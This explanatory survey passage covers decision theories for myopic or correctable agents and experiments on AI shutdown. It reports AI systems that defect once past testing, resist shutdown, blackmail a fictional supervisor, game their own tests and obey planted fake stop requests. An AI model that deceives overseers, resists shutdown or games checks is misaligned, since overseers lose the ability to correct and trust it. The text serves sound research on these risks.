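Shimi and Hubinger propose lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). An LCDT agent starts with an ordinary causal model, finds every path from its decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions, and cuts the last link in each path. It then fills the gap with an estimate of what the other agent will do, calculated from a prior over the LCDT agent's own actions. The prior and the estimate stay the same whichever action the LCDT agent considers.

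In the robot example, the instruction H is the human's decision, so a robot using LCDT cuts the arrow from its first action to H. If it thinks the fixed chance of a request is q, working is worth 10(1 − q) and blocking or provoking is worth 9(1 − q), so it works. Causal indifference gives the same result by fixing one instruction the designer has chosen, while LCDT applies to every node labelled in the model as an agent's decision.

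Shimi and Hubinger test LCDT on problems meant to resemble AI training. In the simplest, the agent earns 1 if it matches a human's choice between two actions. The human picks one with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 3/4, so the agent should pick the second. The agent's decision has no effect on the human, so LCDT has no causal link to cut and gives the right answer.

In a repeated version, an agent can score higher by failing on purpose. The agent knows what the human will do in every round but the last. If it gets all the earlier rounds wrong, the human will copy its final action; otherwise, she will choose at random. Suppose there are nine earlier rounds worth 1 each and a final round worth 20. An agent that answers the earlier rounds correctly expects 9 + 0.5 × 20 = 19, while one that fails them on purpose gets 20. Causal and evidential agents therefore fail on purpose.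 An LCDT agent assumes its earlier answers can't affect the human's last choice, so it answers those rounds correctly.

In one version of the approval problem, a program checks the agent's action directly against the action the human wants, and an LCDT agent chooses the wanted action. In the other, the human looks at the action and then decides whether to approve it. LCDT cuts the link from the action to her judgement, so the agent is indifferent between a good action and a bad one.

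Some problems give the agent an option to self-modify. A causal agent that has to imitate a simulated group of people might alter the simulation so that the people always give the same, easily predicted answer. LCDT cuts the links between the choice to self-modify and the decisions that follow, so the agent sees no benefit in altering anything.

### The deception problem

In Shimi and Hubinger's deception problem, an agent passes through one or more test nodes and then one or more deployment nodes. At each node it either cooperates or defects, but it can't tell which node it is at and doesn't remember earlier ones. Defecting in a test earns 1 and ends the run, because an overseer is watching. Defecting in deployment earns 4. Cooperating moves the agent to the next node, except at the last node, where it ends the run with a payoff of 0.

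Take one test node and one deployment node, and let p be the chance of defecting at each. The agent defects in the test with probability p. It reaches deployment and defects there with probability (1 − p)p. Its expected payoff is therefore

p × 1 + (1 − p)p × 4 = 5p − 4p².

The slope of this expression is 5 − 8p, which is zero at p = 5/8, so the best plan is to defect with probability 5/8. Its expected payoff is 25/16, or about 1.56. Under this plan, the agent passes the test and then defects in 3/8 × 5/8 of all runs, or about 23%.

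Shimi and Hubinger give a figure of 1/3, which they attribute to most analyses of the version with one node of each kind. That figure is right for the absent-minded driver, the puzzle they based the problem on, but the puzzle has different payoffs. A driver who can't tell two exits apart gets 0 for taking the first, 4 for taking the second and 1 for driving past both. If he takes each exit he reaches with probability p, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², which is highest at p = 1/3. Correcting the figure doesn't affect their main point, since an agent that plans ahead still cooperates some of the time to reach deployment.

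An LCDT agent always defects. It cuts the link from its action to the overseer, so it sees no difference between cooperating and defecting in a test, while in deployment defecting is clearly better. Since it might be in either, it defects, and the overseer catches it at the first node. The agent earns only 1, less than it could get by planning. The designers want this loss because defecting reveals the agent's aim while they can still correct it.

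The same tendency would help the overseer who tests a copy of the robot in simulation. An LCDT robot that thought it might be in the simulation would ignore any effect of its action on her verdict, so it would act as it would once deployed.

### What an LCDT agent can't do, and what it might do anyway

An LCDT agent can't plan to get a door opened by asking somebody. It can predict that the door will open if a person decides to open it, but it assumes its request won't change the chance of that decision. In a comment on the post, Holtman pointed out that if a human provides the reward in person, every policy looks equally good to an LCDT agent. If a sensor provides the reward, the agent may do well and has less reason to manipulate bystanders. An LCDT robot would also skip its fault reports, because they affect outcomes only through the human's decisions.

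Shimi and Hubinger accept these limits and have a narrower use in mind. They want the agent to imitate a system whose judgement people trust, such as a hypothetical setup in which a simulated person answers questions with help from other simulated people. The agent needs to predict what that system would do, but it doesn't need to influence anyone. Commenters replied that this moves much of the difficulty into the imitated system. If that system is deceptive, a faithful imitation will be too.

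The cut also depends on a model that labels agents correctly. An LCDT agent that represented a person as a collection of nerve cells, and labeled none of them as agents, could look for inputs that made the cells do what it wanted. Problems remain even when the labels are correct. One commenter described a person about to press one of two buttons. The agent assumes it can't influence which button she presses, but it can swap the wires so that each button does what the other one did. It has no reason to hide the swap, since it doesn't expect hiding it to affect her, but she may not notice.

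Multi-step plans raise a different problem because an LCDT agent also treats its own later decisions as another agent's. It might still start building a factory if its prior made it likely that its later self would finish the job, but it would never begin if the prior assumed that its later self would do nothing. Choosing a prior is therefore difficult for designers, since one that permits useful plans may also permit harmful ones. Shimi and Hubinger left open how to characterise such priors.

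A more basic complaint is that the theory is built on a false assumption, because agents do influence one another. A sufficiently capable system might notice this and stop using the altered model. Hubinger replied that an LCDT agent should know that the links exist but not care about effects that pass through them. On this view, the cut specifies an objective, just as a person may want to succeed without using blackmail while knowing that blackmail works. The agent can keep an accurate model for learning and make the cuts only when it decides. It also has no reason to abandon LCDT, since it does not value changing its own later decisions.

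This answers the worry that better knowledge would undo the design, but the altered model may still be a poor guide to action. Another commenter showed this with the example of a person flying a kite. If the agent burns the kite, the person can no longer move it left or right. But an LCDT agent must keep its old estimate of what she will do, so it may predict both that the kite is ash and that she is probably still flying it. Any score that depends on both the kite and the person could then be meaningless.

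Hubinger accepted the inconsistency and asked what harm would follow. The commenter gave the example of an agent that deletes itself to free disk space because it assumes that its later self will carry on as before. Hubinger answered that the agent would also do this during training, where developers could see it and adjust the objective. LCDT is meant to ensure that an agent misbehaves in deployment only if it also misbehaves in training. That helps if the tests include the situations that matter, but it doesn't protect against harmful actions that the agent had no opportunity to take in testing.

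Even this property can fail if someone runs copies of the agent. Suppose a hostile party simulates 1,000 copies of an LCDT agent and rewards them for a particular action through a simple program. The program isn't an agent, so an LCDT agent still believes its action can influence the program. An agent that thinks it is probably one of the simulated copies may do what the hostile party wants.

### Supposing an action that the agent knows it won't take

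All these theories assume that the agent can make sense of "what would happen if I did this?" for each available action. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why this is hard for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent may be able to predict its action by reading its own program. If it knows that it will work rather than block, the probability that it blocks is 0, and conditioning on blocking means dividing by zero.

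The main example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent searches for proofs about what follows from each action. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so leads to more money than taking the $10, and otherwise takes the $10 by default. An agent that searches for long enough always takes the $5, even though this procedure looks safe.

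Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument has four steps.

1. Suppose a proof of P exists. The agent eventually finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent does get $5.
3. The second half is true as well. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
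4. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove this. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, the system can prove the statement itself. A proof of P therefore exists, and the agent takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent will never discover the mistake by thinking longer, because its own choice makes P true. A robot that reasoned this way could reject a harmless action, such as accepting a correction, because it had "proved" that accepting would be a disaster.

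Structural causal models avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can intervene on its decision, whatever it knows about the mechanism behind it. But someone first has to represent the decision as a separate node. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) accept this as a practical shortcut but doubt that it always lets the agent identify the best action. Holtman deliberately uses the shortcut in designing a planner. A human designer working from outside can easily separate the agent from its surroundings, but an embedded agent can't observe where that boundary lies.

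Adding a little uncertainty about the action doesn't reliably help. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, so it expects that going right would mean it had gone insane and that bad results would follow. So it keeps going left and never finds out whether the right-hand path is better.

A more promising remedy is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random, at moments it can't predict, so that it can learn from experience what each action leads to. But a rare, unpredictable action may have different effects from a regular one. An applicant for a security guard job might get away with a single random theft that nobody could have foreseen, but an interviewer who could read the applicant's policy would refuse the job if that policy included regular theft. Likewise, a robot that blocked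 at random might learn that blocking benefits it, although an overseer who knew that the robot regularly blocked would never deploy it.

### What learners settle on

This difference between an action and a policy determines what some learning agents can learn. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as its actions. In the paper's example, a self-driving car that drives carefully on any single day reduces accidents and adds little time to the journey. But once other drivers know that these cars are always careful, they cut the cars off, and journeys take much longer.

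The agents in the study are value-based learners, such as Q-learning and Sarsa, that increasingly choose the action with the highest estimated reward. Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is the best one available given that the environment is responding to that policy.

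A ratifiable policy can be a poor one. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts 10 in the opaque box with probability p, where p is the agent's chance of taking only that box. The other box always contains 5. Taking only the opaque box is worth 10p on average, and taking both is worth 10p + 5. Taking both is better by 5 whatever p is, so always taking both is the only ratifiable policy, and it earns 5. The overall value of a policy is 5 + 5p, so always taking only the opaque box would earn 10, but a learner that keeps exploring can't settle on that policy.

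In other cases a learner may not settle on a policy at all. Bell and colleagues describe a problem in which Death predicts whether you will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and waits for you there. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can't follow this policy, so it never converges. They also constructed a problem with three actions in which learners that shift more gradually between actions fail to converge too, even though every environment that responds smoothly to the policy has at least one ratifiable policy. Some learners do find the best policy in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy, which is to play each move equally often.

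The theorem applies when an overseer reads the robot's policy before deciding whether to deploy it. Let w be the chance that the robot works, and suppose she deploys it with probability 0.1 + 0.8w. As in the earlier test, a robot that always works has a 90% chance of deployment, and one that always blocks has a 10% chance. Working is worth 5 × (0.1 + 0.8w), and blocking is worth 8.1 × (0.1 + 0.8w). Blocking is better for every value of w, so the only ratifiable policy is always to block. A learner that converges gets 0.81, although it could have had 4.5 by always working.

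This is partly good news for the overseer, because the learner doesn't behave well merely to earn a favourable verdict, and she can see that it blocks. But the theorem requires the learner to keep trying every action. If it stops exploring early enough, the condition is weaker, and any policy that always takes the same action can satisfy it. The robot might then end up always working or always blocking, depending on what it tried first.

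## How far trained systems fit the theory

In the robot example, we decided which variables were the robot's decisions and which was its utility. Nobody makes that choice for a language model trained on text and then rewarded for finishing software tasks. To apply the theory to such a system, we need to know whether it has decisions and utilities in the required sense, whether it has a causal model that a designer could alter, and whether the kind of incentive the theory predicts explains its behavior.

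### Finding an agent by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

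The worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips to the opposite side a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right reaches the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3, so the mouse goes right.

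An experimenter who doesn't know what the mouse wants can find out by changing one mechanism at a time and giving the mouse enough trials to learn about each change.

1. She moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left. The mouse switches to going left.
2. She puts the cheese back and makes the mouse slip three quarters of the time. Going left is again the better choice, and the mouse switches.
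3. She makes the chance of getting cheese the same wherever the mouse lands, and changes the ice again. The mouse doesn't respond, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
4. She makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, and moves the cheese. The mouse doesn't respond this time either, so it had been adapting because of what its choice brought about.

She can now mark the choice as a decision, the cheese as the utility and the position as an ordinary variable. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the right diagram under several assumptions. The experimenter must be able to change every mechanism in a way that agents can learn about. The agents must respond optimally to each change and never switch between equally good policies without a reason. Only decisions may adapt for the sake of their effects.

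The same experiment works on the robot. Suppose blocking no longer affects the human, who now requests shutdown half the time whatever the robot does. Blocking is then worth 4.5 and working is worth 5. If the robot learns this and switches to working, it was blocking to influence her. If it keeps blocking, it either had some other reason or failed to adapt.

Most trained systems would not adapt if their actions began to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues compare them to a thermostat, which would carry on as before if its heater were changed to cool the room. Designers who had known about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat counts as an agent only together with its design process. Likewise, reinforcement learning counts as an agent, but the fixed policy it produces generally doesn't. A language model falls in between because its weights are fixed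 but it can respond to a change described in the prompt. An experiment that retrains the system therefore shows what training selects for, which may differ from what the deployed system would do if its circumstances changed.

### Where the experiment gives the wrong diagram

When two agents share a utility, as in the off-switch game, the procedure wrongly assigns the human's and the robot's decisions to a single agent, because both adapt to the same utility. It also mislabels an agent's decision as an ordinary variable when the agent can affect its utility only through another agent's response to its policy. An overseer who reads the robot's policy before deploying it creates this kind of influence.

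The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If she leaves out the real utility, the procedure labels the variables that cause it as utilities. Kenton and colleagues describe the choice of variables as a frame for the system, and their algorithms offer no way to choose one.

Even so, the experiment can expose modelling mistakes that are easy to make. Paul Christiano pointed out that a modeller could reasonably draw an actor-critic system with the critic as the only agent and accurate prediction as its utility. The path test would find no incentive to control the state of the world or the reward, although the system as a whole plainly acts to influence both. The experiment identifies two agents, so the single-agent test doesn't apply. The missing incentives appear when the actor and critic are drawn as one agent.

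The repaired recommender has a similar problem. If its designers fit the click predictions to data from past users, any change in how posts influence people also changes what the recommender learns to show. The recommender then responds to how people can be influenced, even though the original diagram has no path showing this. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path test is reliable only when no mechanism other than an agent's decision rule depends on another mechanism. This condition is hard to meet for any system whose reward comes from a model of human behaviour.

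### What an adaptable agent has to know

Causal indifference and planning in an altered world both require a causal model that can be altered. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that adapts well enough to changes in its environment has learned such a model.

To see why, suppose a gambler notices that Mr Jones's sprinkler is off and bets on whether his grass is green. On an ordinary day she should bet that it is green, but not if she hears that a neighbour has shut off the water, since the chance of rain is only 30%. To bet well on both kinds of day, she has to know that the sprinkler doesn't cause the weather.

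The proof reverses this reasoning to infer the agent's knowledge from its choices. Suppose the gambler instead bets on whether it will rain. An experimenter makes it rain with probability p, otherwise leaves the weather alone, and tells her p. If the natural chance of rain is 30%, the overall chance is p + 0.3(1 − p), which passes one half when p is 2/7. An experimenter who sees her switch her bet at that point can infer the 30%. With enough experiments of this kind, Richens and Everitt recover the whole causal graph of the variables that affect the utility, along with their probabilities.

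The theorem makes strong demands on the agent and its task:

- The agent chooses well after every "local" intervention on every variable in the environment, and after every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value or reversing it.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect its utility by way of the environment. A bet satisfies this condition because it doesn't change the weather.
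- The experimenter already knows the agent's utility function.

The theorem covers almost all environments, except a few finely tuned ones in which a variable has no effect on the best choice. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible performance, errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing.

The third condition excludes the shutdown problem from the theorem, because the robot's first action changes what the human does. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to extend to such cases, since the condition mainly simplifies the proofs. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, makes that extension.

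### Agents with many goals

A second theorem concerns agents that can pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can achieve up to n sub-goals in order. Such an agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An experimenter offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and infers from its first move which one is easier to achieve. From many such choices, the experimenter can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

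√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an agent that handles 101 sub-goals with δ = 0.1, the estimate of a transition probability of 0.5 is accurate to within about 0.075. For a probability of 0.001, the error can be as large as about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not learn about unlikely transitions at all. If people rarely ask an agent to shut down, a shutdown request may be one of these transitions.

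When the method was tested in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the agent failed completely at some goals of every length, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered model still shrank in proportion to 1/√n.

Handling many goals requires less causal knowledge than handling many environments. If two variables change at the same moment, an agent can usually plan well without knowing which one causes the other, as long as nobody interferes with either. But it needs to know the direction of causation to evaluate an intervention on one of them.

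*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that can't observe everything, and requires success only on a narrower set of goals. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if the agent isn't competent at its goals, an experimenter can recover a model that makes the agent's behaviour look sensible but misdescribes the environment. Someone has to check the model against the real world, and rare transitions are often the hardest parts to get right.

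### Why the model may be out of reach

The theorems on world models establish that a policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model. Editing the reconstructed model wouldn't change the policy, just as crossing out a street on a map drawn from a taxi driver's routes wouldn't change the routes. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that being able to reconstruct a model doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the 2024 theorem leaves open how the agent represents the model internally, or whether it does so at all.

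A designer could still build a new planner around the reconstructed model, for instance by using it as the prediction function in Holtman's planning world. That would replace the original agent instead of correcting it. Extracting the model would also be hard, because the 2024 method requires unlimited exact queries about what the agent would do in each altered environment. The extracted model may not include a variable for the human's instruction.

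We can't tell from behaviour alone both what an agent believes and what it wants without further assumptions. A robot that never hides its mistakes may not mind being stopped, or it may mind very much but think that hiding them wouldn't work. Only the first robot is safe to leave alone, because the second would block correction if it discovered a way to do so. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a world model guides the agent, and derive bounds on how well anyone can predict its behaviour in a new environment from its past behaviour.

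A system may also predict its own future well without knowing what would happen if it acted differently. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) distinguishes a model of a system's usual interactions from a model that covers actions the system never takes. The first can be compact even when the second isn't. A language model trained on records of ordinary work might therefore continue those records accurately and still be unreliable about the consequences of an action that nobody in them took. A planner needs the second kind of model to compare doing its work with blocking correction.

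Looking inside a system can provide more direct evidence. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2022) on a small GPT model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model's activations contained a representation of the board, and when the researchers altered it, the model's predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training. So researchers can edit what a trained network represents, at least when they can list the relevant features in advance, as with Othello's 64 squares. It would be much harder to find and edit everything in a large model that depends on whether someone wants to switch it off.

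### Language models that are told to stop

We can observe what these systems do when someone tries to stop them, whatever internal models they contain. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish published a widely discussed test of this in 2026, using AI models from 2025. As Thorstad describes it, thirteen models had to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they learned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still went on to answer later problems.

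OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow shutdown even if it interrupted its task, but in only 2% when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Thorstad thinks these numbers are weak evidence about catastrophic cases because the models would have harmed nobody by continuing, the study used a single task, and most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from one model. He also cites a reanalysis by Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who changed the instructions for three leading models. Resistance disappeared entirely when the instructions explained how to comply, which was to keep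 using the command that fetched the next problem. It also disappeared when the models learned that the operators wanted to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

*ShutdownMod*, from October 2026, covers newer models and many more situations. It cuts off a recording of an AI agent at work, inserts a shutdown request and observes what a model does next. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request comes from its trusted operator. The tests used 50 tasks from each of two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 recorded sessions with real developers from the SWE-chat collection. Seven models, six wordings of the request and ten interruption points brought the total to 63,000 tests.

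Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Rates varied widely between models. A separate set of runs left out the signature check and any mention of a trusted operator. In another set, the researchers planted fake requests to stop in data the models were reading, so stopping was the wrong response.

| Model | Failed to comply, SWE-chat | Failed to comply, Terminal-Bench | Same, without signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
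|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.1% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When requests carried no signature, the models that obeyed genuine ones most reliably also tended to obey fake ones. This is the earlier problem of deciding which variable counts as the human's instruction, because anyone who can write a stop request can control a system that responds to all such requests.

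The experiment comes close to testing the definition of obedience, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The researchers insert the request at a point they choose, whatever the agent has been doing, so they set H by intervention. The definition requires a probability of 1, so even a 0.3% failure rate falls short. The measurement of S is weaker, because a model's announcement that it will stop doesn't prove that the process and everything it started would stay off.

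The tests also leave out the robot's first decision. *ShutdownMod* acknowledges that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for shutdown would get a perfect score. Thorstad describes an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which the model could act to prevent a shutdown request, and Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor who was planning to shut it down. Every goal in *ShutdownMod* came from the prompt, so the results don't cover goals that a model might have acquired in training.

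Models that recognise a test may behave better than they otherwise would. Two other AI models judged how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. They gave the benchmark transcripts average scores above 0.9 even before the shutdown request appeared. The SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it, close to the 0.81 for a reference set of transcripts from real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore a more credible guide to ordinary work, although the judges' scores don't show what the tested models noticed.

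### Telling a motive from a misunderstanding

A model may keep working after a request to stop because it has an incentive to finish its task, because it has an incentive to keep running, or because it made an error about which instruction takes priority or how to comply. All three produce the same behaviour, but the causal theory describes only the two incentives.

*ShutdownMod* analyses the reasons models gave for not stopping. On Terminal-Bench, the most common was that the request looked suspicious (39% of failures). On SWE-chat, it was that the task came first (26%). In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine and still postponed stopping because its finished work was "unsubmitted". Doubts about authority can't explain most of the SWE-chat failures, since 61% came after the model had received confirmation of the signature. But in 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures, the model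 agreed to stop and then selected "postpone", which looks more like confusion about the options than resistance. On SWE-bench, models gave no reason in over half the failures. The reasons models do give may also not be what caused their behaviour.

Kenton and colleagues' definition suggests a better test, in which the request stays the same but what shutdown causes changes. Suppose another machine takes over whenever the robot stops and earns the full 10 for the task, and the robot values that result as much as its own. Working is then worth 10 whether or not a request comes, and blocking is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. A robot that was blocking to get the task done will now work. A robot that wants to keep running still has a reason to block, and a robot that misread its instructions will still misread them.

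| Change to the test | If the model wants to finish the task | If it wants to keep running | If it misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another system will finish the work | Resistance falls | No change | No change |
| The operator will restart the model, too late to finish the work | No change | Resistance falls | No change |
| The instructions explain exactly how to comply | Depends on how much it values obedience | Depends on how much it values obedience | Resistance falls |

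Rajamanoharan and Nanda's first result belongs in the last row and suggests that the models had misunderstood. It doesn't rule out a motive, because a model could want to finish its task and still give way to a clear instruction, as Thorstad's dog does. Their second result is stronger evidence against a wish to keep running, because resistance disappeared when the models learned that their operators would wipe them, which should have made a model with that wish resist more. A wish to finish the task is harder to exclude, because a more capable replacement might solve the problems too, and the explanation also made the request clearer.

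Some of the *ShutdownMod* results are consistent with a tendency to finish the task. Of the six requests, the one with the lowest failure rate on all three sets of tasks stated that the requesting team had cancelled the model's task and wouldn't use its changes, so carrying on would achieve nothing. On SWE-bench, the failure rate also rose from 0.3% to 1.2% over the course of the recordings, partly because more models claimed to be nearly finished.

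Other results fit the theory less well. On Terminal-Bench, failures peaked at 4.5% around the middle of the recordings and fell to 1.9% at the end. On SWE-chat, an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer had a failure rate of 0.4%, almost as low as the 0.3% for a cancelled task, even though nobody had cancelled anything. A plain "Stop now, please" had a failure rate of 2.7%. Because the six requests differ in both wording and consequences, comparing them can't separate the effect of one from the effect of the other.

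A cleaner experiment would word the request the same way every time and vary the stated consequences elsewhere, for example in project documents that the model reads before the request. Even then, the new information might change the model's goals as well as its beliefs, as may have happened when a user told GPT-4 that he already knew how to make an explosive. The experiment would also have to confirm that the model had understood the change, because a model that missed it would behave just like one that lacked the motive.

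Motives are even harder to establish outside a planned experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, nevertheless concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

### Training without the incentive

If developers can't find and edit an agent's model, they can still change what training rewards. *MONA* (Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) does this by optimising one step at a time, using an overseer's approval in place of later rewards.

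Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward for passing its own tests.
- A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning a sensitive detail about the applicant, and then decided on the loans. The reward favoured biased decisions.
- An agent in a small grid world moved boxes while a camera monitored it.

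In each setting, ordinary training led the agent to use an early step to obtain reward the designers didn't intend. It wrote tests that were too easy, passed on the forbidden detail or interfered with the camera. Agents trained with *MONA* didn't learn these strategies, even though the overseer couldn't detect them. These agents earned less of the flawed reward and did better at what the designers wanted.

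In the robot example, ordinary training reinforces blocking because blocking earns 8.1 on average and working earns 5. Suppose an overseer instead rates the first action by how well it advances the task, and gives 10 for working and 9 for blocking. The robot then learns to work, even if the overseer doesn't know that blocking affects her later decision.

The same arrangement can make an agent less capable. Suppose an odd-looking first step would let the robot earn 15 later. Ordinary training could discover this by trial and error, but if the overseer doesn't see the point of the step and gives it a 3, the robot trained with *MONA* never learns to take it. The method therefore keeps the robot from learning good plans that the overseer can't recognise, as well as bad ones.

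Richens and colleagues' results on world models help explain this trade-off. They prove that an agent can be optimal at reaching immediate goals even if its policy reveals nothing about how the environment works. World models become necessary only for goals that take several steps. Under *MONA*, the overseer can supply the foresight, so the training puts less pressure on the agent to develop its own. But a language model has already learned a good deal about the world before this training begins. If it has also learned to resist being stopped, *MONA* will discourage that only where the overseer notices a step she dislikes.
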